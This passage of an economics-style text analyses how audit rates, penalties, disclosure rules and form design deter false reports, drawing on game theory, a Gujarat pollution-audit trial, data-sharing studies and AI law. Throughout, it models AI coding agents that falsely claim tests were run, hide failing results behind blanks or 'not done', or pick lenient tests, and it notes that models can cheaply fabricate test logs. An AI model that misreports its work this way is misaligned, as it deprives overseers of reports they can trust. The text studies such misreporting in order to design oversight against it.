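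### When nobody makes the reviewer audit

So far we have assumed that the developer keeps to the audit rate she chose. This is hard to do. If the rate deters false answers, every "checked" she receives is true, so each audit takes time and finds nothing. In a busy week she might skip the audits and see nothing go wrong. But reporters who expect her to skip them have no reason to answer honestly.

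Economists call this an inspection game. Let an audit cost the developer c, and let L be her loss when she accepts a false "checked". She audits willingly only if the share of false answers among the "checked" ones, multiplied by L, is at least c. If nobody lies, she doesn't audit. If she doesn't audit, everybody who skipped the check lies, and then auditing is worthwhile again. The only stable position is the one where she is indifferent, so lying settles at the level where

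false share of "checked" answers = c/L.

Suppose an audit costs a tenth of what a false acceptance does. She is then indifferent between auditing and accepting a "checked" answer when such answers are true 90% of the time. With π = 0.6, the false share is 0.4λ/(0.6 + 0.4λ), which equals 0.1 when λ = 1/6. The non-checkers must also be indifferent, or they would all lie or all tell the truth. An audit rate of G/(G + F) makes them indifferent. With G = 1 and F = 4, she audits a fifth of the answers, the same rate as before, but now one non-checker in six lies.

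Raising the penalty does not make the answers more reliable once the developer adjusts her audit rate. If she raised F from 4 to 9 and kept auditing at the old rate, lying would stop and her audits would find nothing, so she audits half as often and lying returns to one in six. To make the answers more reliable, she has to lower the audit cost, c, relative to the damage. If attaching the log to the report halves c, the false share falls to 5%.

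A field can also become uninformative when most agents do check. If 95% of agents check and all the others lie, only 5% of the "checked" answers are false. Because 5% is below a c/L of 0.1, no audit is worth making. Every agent then writes "checked", and the developer learns nothing from the answer beyond the 95% rate she already expected.

Reviewers probably don't follow this reasoning exactly. They seldom know the false share, and habit may keep them auditing long after it stops being worthwhile. The argument still seems right in direction, and it gives a way to estimate the value of committing to an audit rate. Let c = 1 and L = 10, and consider 100 reports. Without commitment, the developer receives about 67 "checked" answers and loses 1 on each on average, either by auditing it or by taking a one-in-ten chance of losing 10, for a total of about 67. If she could commit to auditing a fifth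 of the answers, and reporters who gain nothing by lying told the truth, she would receive 60 true answers and audit 12 of them, for a total of 12.

She can commit herself by giving up the decision. A program can randomly select reports to audit as they arrive and withhold acceptance until someone has audited them. Or she can assign the audits to someone whose job is auditing and who doesn't suffer when the work is late.

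### Lies that are expensive to tell

A false answer can take effort even if nobody audits it. A manager who overstates profits, for example, has to spend time making the accounts consistent. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, treats this effort as one source of lying costs, along with the expected penalty from random audits and people's reluctance to lie. He studies what happens to reports when larger lies cost more.

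His model puts a ceiling on claims, which the padded earnings report described earlier lacked. In his worked example, a true value t lies anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal likelihood, and we can read it as test coverage. The reporter claims m and the reviewer forms an estimate a. She wants a to equal t, while the reporter would like it to be t + b. The reporter's total loss is

(a − t − b)² + k(m − t)²,

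where k sets how expensive lying is.

Consider a reporter at t who thinks of passing for someone slightly better. The benefit depends on b, how much more credit the reporter wants. The extra cost depends on k, on how large the lie already is, and on how quickly claims rise with true coverage. For reporters to stay distinguishable, the two must balance at every level:

b = k × (m − t) × (the rise in m for each unit of t).

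A reporter at 0 claims 0. Everybody above that overstates, by an amount that grows towards b/k. Claims therefore reach 100% while true coverage is still well short of it, and from some point on, reporters can only crowd together at the top. Kartik proves that this always happens in his setting, however expensive lying is. Setting b = 1, so that even a reporter with no coverage would like the reviewer to believe 100%, his equations give these results:

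| Cost of lying (k) | What a reporter at 50% claims | Reporters the reviewer can tell apart | Her estimate when she reads "100%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 or less | 100% | None | 50% |
| 1 | 100% | Those below about 9% | 54% |
| 4 | 74% | Those below about 62% | 81% |
| 20 | 55% | Those below about 92% | 96% |

In the third row, no reporter whose true coverage is below 62% deceives a reviewer who knows how much reporters exaggerate. She takes a claim of 74% to mean true coverage of 50%, and if she wants coverage of at least 60%, she accepts claims of 84% and above. Reporters still have to exaggerate, because she would take an honest claim of 50% to mean true coverage of about 28%. They therefore risk the penalty for a false answer without misleading her. The field is much less useful to a reviewer who needs to distinguish 75% coverage from 100%, because reporters at both levels claim 100%.

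Kartik also lets the reporter withhold the figure without penalty. The pattern is the same if the reviewer treats silence like the worst possible report. As k grows, reports approach the truth, and as k shrinks towards 0, everybody claims the maximum, as with the typed coverage figures.

All this depends on the reader knowing how much to subtract. *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) examines the case where some readers don't. In its model, claims have no upper limit, as in a field for the number of tests run, and the reporter loses nothing directly by lying. Suppose a fifth of readers believe whatever they read, and the reporter wants readers, on average, to credit it with 50 more tests than it ran. It overstates by 250. The believers are wrong by 250, the other readers subtract 250 and get the right number, and the average error is the 50 the reporter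 wanted.

If only one reader in twenty were credulous, the overstatement would be 1,000. The exaggeration grows as fewer readers are credulous, so those who still believe the report are misled by more. A template with many readers can therefore work well for specialists and badly mislead someone who opens it once a year. Kartik and his co-authors see this as a case for rules that protect naive readers, which sophisticated readers wouldn't need.

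A designer can try to raise k by asking for details that are tedious to fake. A person can type "214 passed" in a moment but would need hours to invent 214 consistent entries with plausible running times. A language model could write them in seconds, so asking for detail is likely to deter an AI agent less than it would a human reporter.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best field evidence on audits and penalties comes from Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant chooses and pays an auditor, who visits in three seasons, measures a fixed list of pollutants and enters the readings in a standard report template.

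The penalties were severe on paper. The regulator could decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports and close plants that filed none. But it gave the reports little more than a formal review, because it believed they were unreliable. Plants told researchers they paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 to carry out, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the readings.

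Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment that covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half kept the existing system. For the others, chosen at random, four things changed:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the readings were.
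- Staff from independent engineering colleges returned to a random 20% of the readings and measured the same pollutants at the same places. Auditors knew the rate, but not which readings the colleges would repeat.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

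Each reform changed a term in the deterrence condition. Random assignment and central payment lowered G, since a plant could no longer reward a lenient auditor by hiring it again. The repeat measurements raised q from almost zero to 0.2. The bonus raised F, and so did the higher fee, because losing certification now meant losing better-paid work.

Towards the end, the researchers also had the colleges repeat readings at plants under the old system, without telling the auditors. For suspended particles, an air pollutant with a limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre, the auditors had reported 7% of plants above the limit, while the colleges found 59% above it. The auditors had placed 73% of plants just under the limit, between three quarters of it and the limit itself, where a reading passes without attracting attention. The colleges found 19% in that range.

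Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old system were falsely reported as compliant. The reform cut this share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, but some false reporting remained. For suspended particles, auditors in the reformed group still reported 39% of plants as just below the limit, while repeat measurements found only 14% in that range.

These figures can be used to estimate how informative a report of "compliant" was, assuming that auditors never reported a compliant reading as a violation. Under the old system, about 56% of readings were within the limit and auditors reported about 85% as compliant. They therefore passed 65% of the violations, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.5. A regulator who read "compliant" should have been 66% sure that the reading was within the limit. Under the reform, auditors reported about 67% of readings as compliant when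 about 62% were, which raises the likelihood ratio to about 7 and the regulator's confidence to 92%. These estimates are rough because the colleges took their readings some days after the auditors, and pollution fluctuates.

Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each of the four changes contributed, because the same plants received all four. They had too few plants to test each change separately, and they doubt that some would work alone. Without repeat measurements, for instance, auditors might have taken the higher pay and reported no more accurately. They cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, in which higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

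The evidence on the separate parts of the reform is only suggestive. Reported pollution in the reformed group jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, although that comparison over time was not randomized. Auditors who had recently had a reading repeated also reported more accurately at plants under the old system, perhaps because they now thought somebody might check there too. The same audit firms reported differently at reformed plants and at plants under the old system in the same season, so the reform did not work merely by attracting more honest firms.

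The plants also cut their pollution, by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average. The reduction came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits barely moved. This fits the way the regulator used its powers, which meant that accurate reports put the dirtiest plants at the greatest risk of severe penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was less than 50% over the limit, but in more than 70% where the reading exceeded ten times the limit.

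The trial is strong evidence that people who fill in forms dishonestly will change their behavior when their incentives change, but weaker evidence for any particular audit rate. Its 20% rate matches the worked example only by coincidence, and it did not test 5% or 40%. The trial also lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that auditors might eventually have colluded with the people who checked them.

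### "Data available on request"

Many scientific journals require each article to include a data availability statement, a field for stating whether and how others can obtain the data. A common answer is that the authors will share the data on request, which any reader can test by sending an email.

Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak tested data sharing statements in *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement* (2022). They took articles published in January 2019 in 333 open-access journals that required such a statement, and requested the data for the 1,792 manuscripts whose statements promised to share it. They received 254 replies and data for 122 manuscripts, just under 7%. They concluded that this was no better than the rate for authors who make no such statement. If so, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and the promise is boilerplate that authors would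 include whatever the facts.

A promise can fail for innocent reasons, such as a changed email address or a student who left with the files, so silence doesn't prove that the authors were lying when they wrote the statement. But the deterrence condition predicts much the same result whatever their motives. The statement helps to get the article published, and few people ever ask for the data. An author who ignores a request usually loses nothing, and occasional tests can't change behaviour when F is 0.

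A claim that the data are already public is easier to test because the reader only has to follow a link. Hamilton, Page and colleagues (2022) examined a random sample of 306 cancer articles in *How often do cancer researchers make their data and code available*. Fifty-nine contained a statement that their data were public, and inspection confirmed this for 49. Only one article's data met key parts of the FAIR principles, a widely used standard for making data easy to find and reuse.

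Easy checking doesn't guarantee a good result, however. Times Higher Education's *Tackle ‘weak’ enforcement of data sharing rules, journals told* cites a study of 7,750 biomedical papers in which 9% pledged to make all their data public and only 3% did. The two studies covered different papers and may have counted different things as sharing, so it is hard to say how reliable the claim usually is. Journals disclose little about how they monitor or enforce these rules, and an audit rate can't deter authors if nobody has set one.

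### What the law charges for a false answer

Legislators have begun to set penalties for false statements by AI developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), enacted in 2025, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework. It prohibits them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or about whether they follow that framework. The state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The act defines large developers as those with yearly revenue above $500 million, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of their yearly revenue.

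Article 101 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, allows the European Commission to fine providers of general-purpose AI models for, among other things, supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so for large providers it rises with turnover.

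Suppose a false statement is worth 10 million, in dollars or euros, to a company with a turnover of 10 billion. Under the deterrence condition, if a single $1 million California penalty were the company's only loss, the chance of being caught would have to exceed 90% to deter lying. With the European maximum of €300 million, a chance of just over 3% would be enough. The true figures will be closer together because actual fines can fall well below the maximum, several false statements may count as several violations, and a company caught lying about safety could lose customers worth far more than the California penalty.

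California's law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, and the European law allows a fine only for intent or negligence. These limits make a heavy penalty less likely for a reporter who was merely wrong, but they also give a liar a defence, which lowers the chance that F is paid.

Neither law sets how often a company's answers must be audited. The European Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, so it can contradict a false reply. SB 53 protects certain employees who report violations, and one of them might expose a false statement that no outsider could detect. Under either law, q will depend on how often regulators use these powers and how often employees come forward. Gujarat's auditors also worked under severe written penalties, but about 29% of their readings falsely showed compliance before anyone went back to repeat the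 measurements.

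## Deciding what a blank or "not checked" answer means

The lies considered so far were claims of a check that never took place. A reporter can also lie by hiding a check that it ran, as when an agent gets a bad test result and leaves the field blank or writes "not checked".

Unraveling doesn't prevent this if the agent can pass for one with no result. *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2024) traces the study of this problem to Dye (1985) and Jung and Kwon (1988).

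### How much a blank can hide

Suppose the handover form has a field for the score on a set of month-end tests, from 0 if they all fail to 1 if they all pass. Every score in that range is equally likely. With probability p, the agent ran the tests before its time ran out. If it did, it has a signed certificate of the score, which it can attach or withhold but can't forge. The developer sees only what the agent attaches, and the agent wants her estimate of the score to be as high as possible.

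If p = 0.75, then out of 100 agents, 75 have a score and 25 don't. If the developer reads a blank as 0.5, the average of all scores, every agent with a score below 0.5 leaves the field blank. About 38 agents do so, and their scores average 0.25. Counting the 25 agents without a score at 0.5 each, the work behind the blanks averages 0.35. She lowers her estimate to 0.35, and the agents with scores between 0.35 and 0.5 now do better by disclosing. The average behind the remaining blanks is 0.334, and her estimate eventually settles at one third. In the earlier coverage example the estimate fell to 0, but here it stays higher because some agents leave the field blank only because they have no score.

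To find the resting point t for any p, note that her estimate of a blank must equal the average of the work behind it:

t = [(1 − p) × ½ + pt × ½t] / [(1 − p) + pt].

The first term on top stands for the agents without a score, and the second for those hiding a score below t, which averages half of t. Solving for t gives

t = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) / p.

| Agents that have a score (p) | Scores they hide | Reports with a blank | Blanks that hide a score |
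|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Below 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 75% | Below 0.33 | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | Below 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 99% | Below 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

As testing becomes more common, blanks become rarer and more suspicious. A designer can use this by making the tests easy to run, since lack of time is a poor excuse for skipping a test that takes ten seconds.

The developer's suspicion also affects honest agents who really did not test their work. At p = 0.75, she values their work at one third, although it would average one half. If she accepts only work she values at 0.4 or more, she rejects all 25 of these agents because 25 others are hiding their test results.

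The calculation also assumes that agents fail to run the tests for reasons unrelated to the quality of their work. That is generous to those agents, because one that ran out of time to run the tests may well have rushed the code too. If untested work would have averaged 0.3 instead of 0.5, the estimate for a blank would settle at about 0.22.

### Asking whether the test was run

Now suppose the report has a required field, "Were the month-end tests run?", and the developer can easily catch a false "no" by reading the testing service's log of runs. An agent with a score of 0.2 then has to answer "yes", and a "yes" without a score can only mean that the agent is hiding one. Unraveling therefore works fully among the 75 agents that answer "yes", and they all disclose their scores. The 25 agents that answer "no" get the 0.5 that their work deserves.

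If she can't see the log, the 25 agents with scores below a third answer "no" along with the 25 that ran nothing. She has to value a "no" exactly as she valued the blank, so the threshold stays at a third. Half of the "no" answers are false, and the longer form gives her no new information.

Still, an agent that ran the tests and answers "no" in the unverified field is lying, unlike one that leaves a line empty, and a later audit could expose the lie. Suppose the developer audits a fifth of the "no" answers. When she catches a lie, she values the work at 0 and the agent loses a further 1, as much as the whole range of scores. If she values an unaudited "no" at N, hiding a score brings the agent 0.8N − 0.2 on average. Working out N as before gives 0.39, and only agents with scores below 0.11 still hide them. One "no" in four is then false instead of one in two, and she values the honest agents'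 unaudited work at 0.39 instead of 0.33.

### Reasons not to look

A drawback of a verified "no" is that agents can give it safely. On the form without the extra field, an agent that runs no tests gets 1/3, while one that runs them gets the higher of its score and 1/3, which averages 5/9. Running the tests is therefore worth 2/9, or about 0.22, to the agent. With the verified field, an agent that answers "no" gets 0.5, and one that runs the tests gets its true score, which also averages 0.5. If the tests take any effort, the agent does better to skip them and truthfully say so.

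Matthews and Postlewaite made this argument about sellers in 1985. As Escudé describes their model, a seller chooses whether to test its product, and it can prove a test result but can't prove that it hasn't tested. When testing is free and disclosure is voluntary, a seller always gains by testing in private, because it can hide a bad result. Buyers know this, so they don't believe a seller that claims not to have tested. They assume the worst if a seller reports no result, and sellers therefore disclose every result. If a rule requires sellers that test to disclose their results, buyers can believe a seller that says it hasn't tested, and some sellers may then choose not to test.

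Such a rule has much the same effect whether it covers the test result or only the fact that somebody ran the test. Once the developer can verify that an agent ran the month-end tests, the agent will show her the score even if the rule doesn't cover it. Either version of the rule protects an agent that didn't run the tests.

Shavell (1994) was less worried about this loss of incentive, because sellers who may withhold bad news have too strong a reason to investigate. In the example, the tests are worth 0.22 to the agent even if the developer would do the same thing whatever the score. A duty to disclose removes that private gain. Whether the remaining incentive to test is strong enough depends on who benefits from the information. A seller benefits if buyers pay more for a product whose quality they know, but a coding agent does not benefit if it gets the same credit for tested and untested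 work.

The developer therefore has to decide how to treat a truthful "no". If she accepts work with an estimate of at least 0.4, untested work is accepted, and running the tests only lowers an agent's chance of acceptance from 100% to 60%. If she requires 0.6, untested work is rejected, and running the tests gives the agent a 40% chance. Treating "not checked" leniently, as in the earlier example of provisional acceptance, makes both lying and checking less attractive. Where the tests take few resources to run, she can avoid the problem by having the testing service run them on every delivery, so that nobody can truthfully answer "no".

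Agents can also choose how many tests to run. Emeric Henry modelled a similar choice in 2009, in which a researcher can hide failed experiments and the audience can't see how many were run. Suppose each test run either passes or fails, and the developer starts with no idea of the pass rate. She expects four runs and counts any missing one as a failure, so after s passes she estimates the pass rate as (s + 1)/6. If an agent does three runs and reports them all, her estimate averages 0.42, and a fourth run raises that to 0.5. If she could see that the agent had done only three, her estimate would average 0.5 anyway, and the agent would gain nothing from a fourth. Hiding the number of runs can therefore lead to more testing, as it does in Henry's model, because the reporter has to convince its audience that it isn't hiding failures. This depends on the developer having a firm idea of how many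 runs to expect, because otherwise an agent can do nine and show her only the best.

Escudé considers a subtler way of not looking. The sender acquires information for free and in secret, choosing how much to find out about something that is either true or false. What it can claim depends on what it learned. Suppose a date fix is equally likely to be good or bad, and the developer accepts it if she is at least 60% sure that it is good. A perfect test gets the agent's work accepted half the time. A lenient test that passes every good fix and two thirds of the bad ones gets it accepted five times in six, because a pass leaves the developer exactly 60% sure. Two in five of the fixes she accepts are then bad, even though the agent told her everything it learned, because it chose to learn less.

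Escudé proves that this pattern is general. If the sender can prove anything better than what the receiver already believes, in every equilibrium the receiver learns exactly what the sender discovered, and the sender can influence the receiver only by choosing what not to learn. The receiver does best when the sender can prove only conclusive good news and anything short of that counts as mere talk, because the sender then has to find out the truth. A template could approximate this by naming the exact test and giving no credit for weaker ones. But real tests are seldom free or conclusive, so a field that rejected all partial evidence might stay empty.

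### How people read silence

These calculations credit the developer with working out what a blank probably hides. In experiments, most people get only part of the way.

The 2015 working paper by Jin and colleagues describes the laboratory game mentioned at the start. A computer showed one player, the sender, a secret number from 1 to 5, each equally likely. The sender could report the true number or skip, which left the message area blank on the screen of the other player, the receiver. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more the closer the guess was to the number, and senders earned more the higher the guess was. In the main study, 212 students played 45 rounds, swapping roles at random and never learning whether their guesses were right. Every receiver knew that the sender had seen the number, so a blank could not mean that the sender didn't know it.

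Senders reported 6% of the 1s, 41% of the 2s, 89% of the 3s and nearly all the higher numbers. The numbers left blank averaged 1.58, but receivers' guesses averaged 2.02. Almost a fifth of the guesses were 3, the midpoint of the scale, as if a blank carried no information. More than half of the receivers never guessed 1.5, the best available guess.

The receivers seemed to know roughly what senders were doing, but they didn't use that knowledge when guessing. In a second laboratory, the researchers asked 120 people how often senders had reported each number. Their answers implied that the withheld numbers averaged about 0.35 less than they had been guessing. Another 38 people guessed numbers that they had withheld themselves in earlier rounds, and their guesses were still 0.34 too high. A further 34 played against a computer programmed to withhold a number whenever doing so was to its advantage.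 Their guesses fell by only 0.10, which could easily have been chance, so people may be no more suspicious of a blank when a computer leaves it.

Feedback largely fixed the problem. When the researchers told a separate group of 34 the true number after every round, the average guess for a blank fell to 1.23 by the last ten rounds. Senders responded by reporting 85% of the 2s. A reviewer rarely gets that much feedback, but random audits of blank fields would give her some.

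A summary of past behaviour also helped, provided it covered the blanks. Jin and colleagues showed 34 players how often senders had reported and withheld each number. The players' typical distance from the best guess fell from 0.72 to 0.55, and the share of 2s that senders reported rose from 46% to 74%. Another group saw only the average of the reported numbers, and their guesses got slightly worse. A developer who tallies how many audited blanks hid a bad result would have the more useful kind of summary.

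A reviewer who reads blanks optimistically also gives reporters more reason to hide things. If the developer in the month-end example read blanks as 0.45 instead of 0.33, about 34 agents in 100 would hide a score, up from 25.

*Hiding a Flaw?* (Farina and Leccese, 2025) tested whether a blank looks more suspicious on a form where the other lines have answers. The experiment used 120 students at the University of Maryland. Half played much the same game as before, with one secret number. In the other half, senders had two independent numbers and could report both, one or neither. Players kept the same role for 50 rounds and got no feedback.

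Senders with two numbers to report disclosed 33% of the 1s and 2s, compared with 17% in the one-number game. In more than a third of rounds, they disclosed one number and withheld the other, usually the lower. Their stated beliefs suggest they disclosed more because they thought a missing number would look worse next to a disclosed one. They expected receivers to guess 1.97 when both numbers were missing but only 1.75 when one was.

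The receivers didn't react that way. Those who saw one number and one gap were no more suspicious than those who saw two gaps. They guessed 2.25 for a hidden number in the one-number game, where the true average was 1.79, and 2.58 in the two-number game, where it was about 1.87. A template with several fields may therefore lead reporters who fear a suspicious reader to disclose more bad news, even when the actual reader isn't suspicious. That benefit might disappear once reporters learn how people read their blanks.

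In both experiments the sender always had something to disclose. Farina and Leccese mention two other experiments, by King and Wallin and by Dickhaut and colleagues, in which the sender might have had no information, and say the results were broadly in line with the theory. But in those experiments receivers bid against one another in auctions, which is quite unlike one person reading a form.

The experiments provide little evidence on whether a label works better than a blank space. Receivers in Farina and Leccese's study saw the words "No message", while those in Jin and colleagues' study saw an empty space, and in the one-number games both groups guessed about 0.45 too high. This suggests that a neutral label has little effect, but the studies also differed in their players, roles and permitted guesses. Neither tested a pointed label such as "the sender chose not to show you this number".

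### Separate codes and a default for blanks

"Not checked" can cover several different situations. The agent may never have run the tests, or may have run them and kept the result back. The change might have nothing to do with dates. Or a second agent may have taken over halfway through the task without knowing what the first one did. A form that gives each situation its own code makes the reporter commit to one of them, and lets the developer attach a different consequence to each:

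| Code | Record that could contradict it | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Not done | A finished run in the testing service's log | Has the tests run before she decides |
| Done, withheld | None needed, since nobody gains by claiming it falsely | Counts the tests as failed, unless someone she trusts has seen the result |
| Not applicable | A version-control comparison showing a change to date-handling code | Accepts it only where a written rule says the tests don't apply |
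| Unknown | A log entry that the agent could have read | Treats it as "not done" |
| Blank | None, since it claims nothing | Returns the form, or counts the tests as failed |

Separate codes don't reveal hidden results by themselves. An agent that wants to hide a failed test will pick the code that the developer treats most leniently and can't check. If the developer accepts "not applicable" without another look, agents will use it to hide failures, and treating "not done" more strictly will only make them use it more. So the codes with the mildest consequences should be the first to require a supporting record.

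"Done, withheld" is for reporters with a legitimate reason to withhold a result, such as test data that contain customers' bank details. Choosing it brings the worst treatment on the list, but it lets them say openly that a result exists and offer to show it to somebody with permission to see it. Without this code, they would have to leave a blank or give a false answer.

A blank should never get better treatment than the worst code, or reporters will stop choosing codes. The simplest way to ensure this is to have the software refuse incomplete forms. This barely burdens an honest agent, who can always answer "unknown", and it replaces every omission with a statement that an audit could show to be false.

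The developer should also print the consequence beside the field, for example "if blank, count as failed". People in the experiments struggled to work out what silence implied, and a written rule means readers don't have to. Reporters also know in advance how a blank will be treated, so nobody can later claim to have left the field empty by oversight. The rule should stay the same when a deadline is close, for the same reason that the audit rate should stay fixed.

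### Empty fields in NIST's draft templates

*Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), shows how differently a template can treat missing answers. It proposes standard forms for describing AI models and the datasets used to train or test them. NIST published the draft in July 2026 and intends it as the starting point for a voluntary international standard, so "required" means only that a document without the field can't claim to follow the standard.

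The basic form has seven main fields for a dataset and eight for a model. In both, the only required field is the one that identifies the dataset or model. The evaluation field, which covers evidence of quality and fitness for use, is optional. Authors can leave out an optional field, but any field they include must contain relevant information. A reader who finds no evaluation section can't tell whether the developer ran no tests, ran them and disliked the results, or withheld the results for a good reason.

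Anyone can write a stricter version, which the draft calls a profile. A profile can make optional fields required, either always or under stated conditions, and can add new ones. Amironesei and Dunietz supply a default profile for each form:

| Information | Basic form | Default profile |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of a model | Optional | Recommended |
| Checks that a dataset suits its purpose | Optional, as part of evaluation | Required if the dataset has a defined intended use |
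| Personal information in a dataset | No separate field | Required if the dataset is "known to contain" it |
| Analysis of a model's risks | Optional, as part of evaluation | Recommended if the public record traces past harm to this model or similar ones |

A document can leave a "recommended" field empty and still claim to follow the profile. A buyer who sees such a claim should first ask which profile it refers to, since following the basic one guarantees almost nothing about testing.

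The third row raises the problem that Matthews and Postlewaite identified. A provider that searches its dataset and finds home addresses has to say so, while one that never searches can leave the field out. When the field is missing, the reader can't tell whether the dataset is clean or was never searched. A profile could prevent this by including a question for every provider about whether and how it searched for personal information.

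A few lines in the default profiles have explicit codes, so providers can state that nobody annotated the data or that they don't know when the data were collected. The draft has no general set of codes for work a provider didn't do or results it is withholding. It advises providers who can't release a dataset to describe the characteristics readers are likely to need.

This flexibility helps one form serve many kinds of organization, which Amironesei and Dunietz want. They also advise providers to leave out private and proprietary information, as well as details that would help attackers. A long list of required fields might also discourage people from adopting a voluntary standard. But these are better reasons for letting providers withhold a result than for letting them hide that it exists, since answering "done, withheld" would protect a trade secret about as well as leaving out the section.

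A profile could add this without breaking the draft's rules. The existing evaluation field is an awkward place for it because that field is for evidence, and "not done" arguably isn't evidence. The profile's author could instead add a separate required field called "evaluation status" that uses the codes above. Public readers would still have no log of the provider's test runs, so a provider could report a failed evaluation as "not done" at little risk unless an outside evaluator or an employee contradicted it.

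## Choosing which fields to check when only some can be

A developer auditing a report may have time to check only one or two of its lines. If she chooses them well, checking them can also make the lines she skips more reliable.

Suppose the handover form lists ten conditions, such as month ends, leap years and time zones, and the agent marks each one "checked" or "not checked". The agent has checked k of them and marks k + j of them "checked". The developer picks one of the conditions marked "checked" at random and looks for it in the testing service's log. If it is there, she gives one point of credit for every condition marked "checked". Otherwise, she rejects the whole report and gives no credit.

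The report survives with probability k/(k + j) and is then worth k + j points, so the expected credit is

(k/(k + j)) · (k + j) = k.

An honest report also earns k. The agent gains nothing on average by lying, and any further penalty makes lying a losing choice. For an agent that has checked six conditions:

| False claims (j) | Chance that the report survives | Credit if it survives | Expected credit | Expected credit with a further penalty of 2 |
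|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 86% | 7 | 6 | 5.7 |
| 2 | 75% | 8 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 60% | 10 | 6 | 5.2 |

The agent is deterred from lying mainly because it loses the credit for its true answers if she catches a false one. If she struck out only the false line, an agent with six true claims and four false ones would expect 9.6 points. Taking away all the credit is useful with AI agents, which may have little else to lose. An agent that checked nothing has no credit from true answers to lose, but it can't gain by lying either, since whichever claim she picks will be false.

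### Fields of unequal value

Now suppose the form has only two fields. The month-end test is worth 8 points, because that is where the fault first appeared, and the time-zone test is worth 2. An agent that ran only the time-zone test earns 2 points by saying so. If it claims both and the developer tosses a coin to choose which to check, its expected score is half of 10, or 5. The coin toss checks the minor field too often.

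Carroll and Egorov (2019), in *Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification*, propose that when the credit for a report is the sum of the credits for its fields, the reviewer should check each field with a probability equal to its share of the total credit claimed. Here she checks the month-end test 80% of the time. If the agent ran only the time-zone test but claims both, the false claim goes undetected 20% of the time, so the agent expects 2 points, the same as for an honest report.

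No other probabilities work. Take an honest report worth V in total, of which one field contributes v, and an agent that has everything except that field. If it claims the field anyway, she catches it only by checking that field, which she does with probability p. Honesty earns V − v, so she needs

(1 − p)V ≤ V − v, or p ≥ v/V.

The shares v/V add up to 1 across the fields, so meeting the requirement for every field uses all of her checking probability. A further penalty F relaxes the requirement to p ≥ v/(V + F). In the example, the coin toss meets this requirement once F reaches 6. A designer who wants to keep the chances equal for simplicity can therefore either penalize false answers or split the form into fields of similar value.

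To apply the rule, the developer needs to know only how much credit each field brings, not how many agents lie or how good their work usually is. She also has no reason to depart from the rule's probabilities, because she expects the claims to be true whichever field she looks up. But that expectation tempts her to skip the lookup if it takes any effort, as in the inspection game.

Carroll and Egorov's opening example avoids this problem. A firm wants to know a programmer's skill in mathematics and in coding but can test only one. If the firm picks the test, it learns nothing about the other skill. If the candidate picks, he chooses his better subject, and the firm learns that the other skill is no higher. If he reports only the ratio of the two skills, and the firm then picks the test at random with probabilities in the same ratio, it learns both skills.

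In the coverage example, an agent whose tests reach 60% of the date code and 30% of the currency code would report "two to one". The developer measures the date code with probability 2/3 and the currency code with probability 1/3, then works out the other figure from the ratio. She now has a reason to carry out the check, because she can't tell from the ratio alone whether coverage is high or low. If the agent claimed the two were equal, she would infer a total of 120 half the time and 60 the other half, which averages to the true total of 90. An agent that values each extra point less than the one before would do strictly worse by lying, since it would swap a certain 90 for a gamble with the same average.

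### When one check cannot reveal everything

All this assumes that credits for separate fields add up, but in many decisions they don't. A passing test result is worth nothing if it applies to the wrong version of the code. One agent may have a genuine pass on an old version and be tempted to misstate the version, while another may have the right version and be tempted to invent the pass. If the report is worthless unless both fields are true, the developer can deter the first agent only by always checking the version, and the second only by always checking the result. A developer who can check only one field per report therefore can't deter both.

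Carroll and Egorov work out exactly how far a single check can go. Let V(a) be the credit a reporter gets when the reviewer believes that the true answers are a, with no credit when every field is at zero. For any set S of fields, let a|S keep the answers in S and set the others to zero. Give every set S a weight λ(S) of zero or more, so that for each field the weights of the sets containing it add up to 1. The reviewer can learn all the answers from one check if and only if, for every a and every such choice of weights,

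V(a) ≤ the sum over all sets S of λ(S) · V(a|S).

With two fields, this means that the credit for both answers together must not exceed the sum of what each would earn alone. With more fields, the weights matter. Suppose three yes-or-no answers earn 1 point if one or two are true and 2 points if all three are. The condition fails here, even though the fields taken singly earn 3 points in total. Give each of the three pairs a weight of ½, so that the weights on each field add up to 1, as the rule requires. The weighted credits then add up to only 1.5, which is less than the 2 points for all three answers. An agent with two true answers can double its credit by falsely claiming the third, unless the developer checks that field at least half the time. Doing this for all three fields would require probabilities that add up to 1.5, but they can't exceed 1 if she can check only one field.

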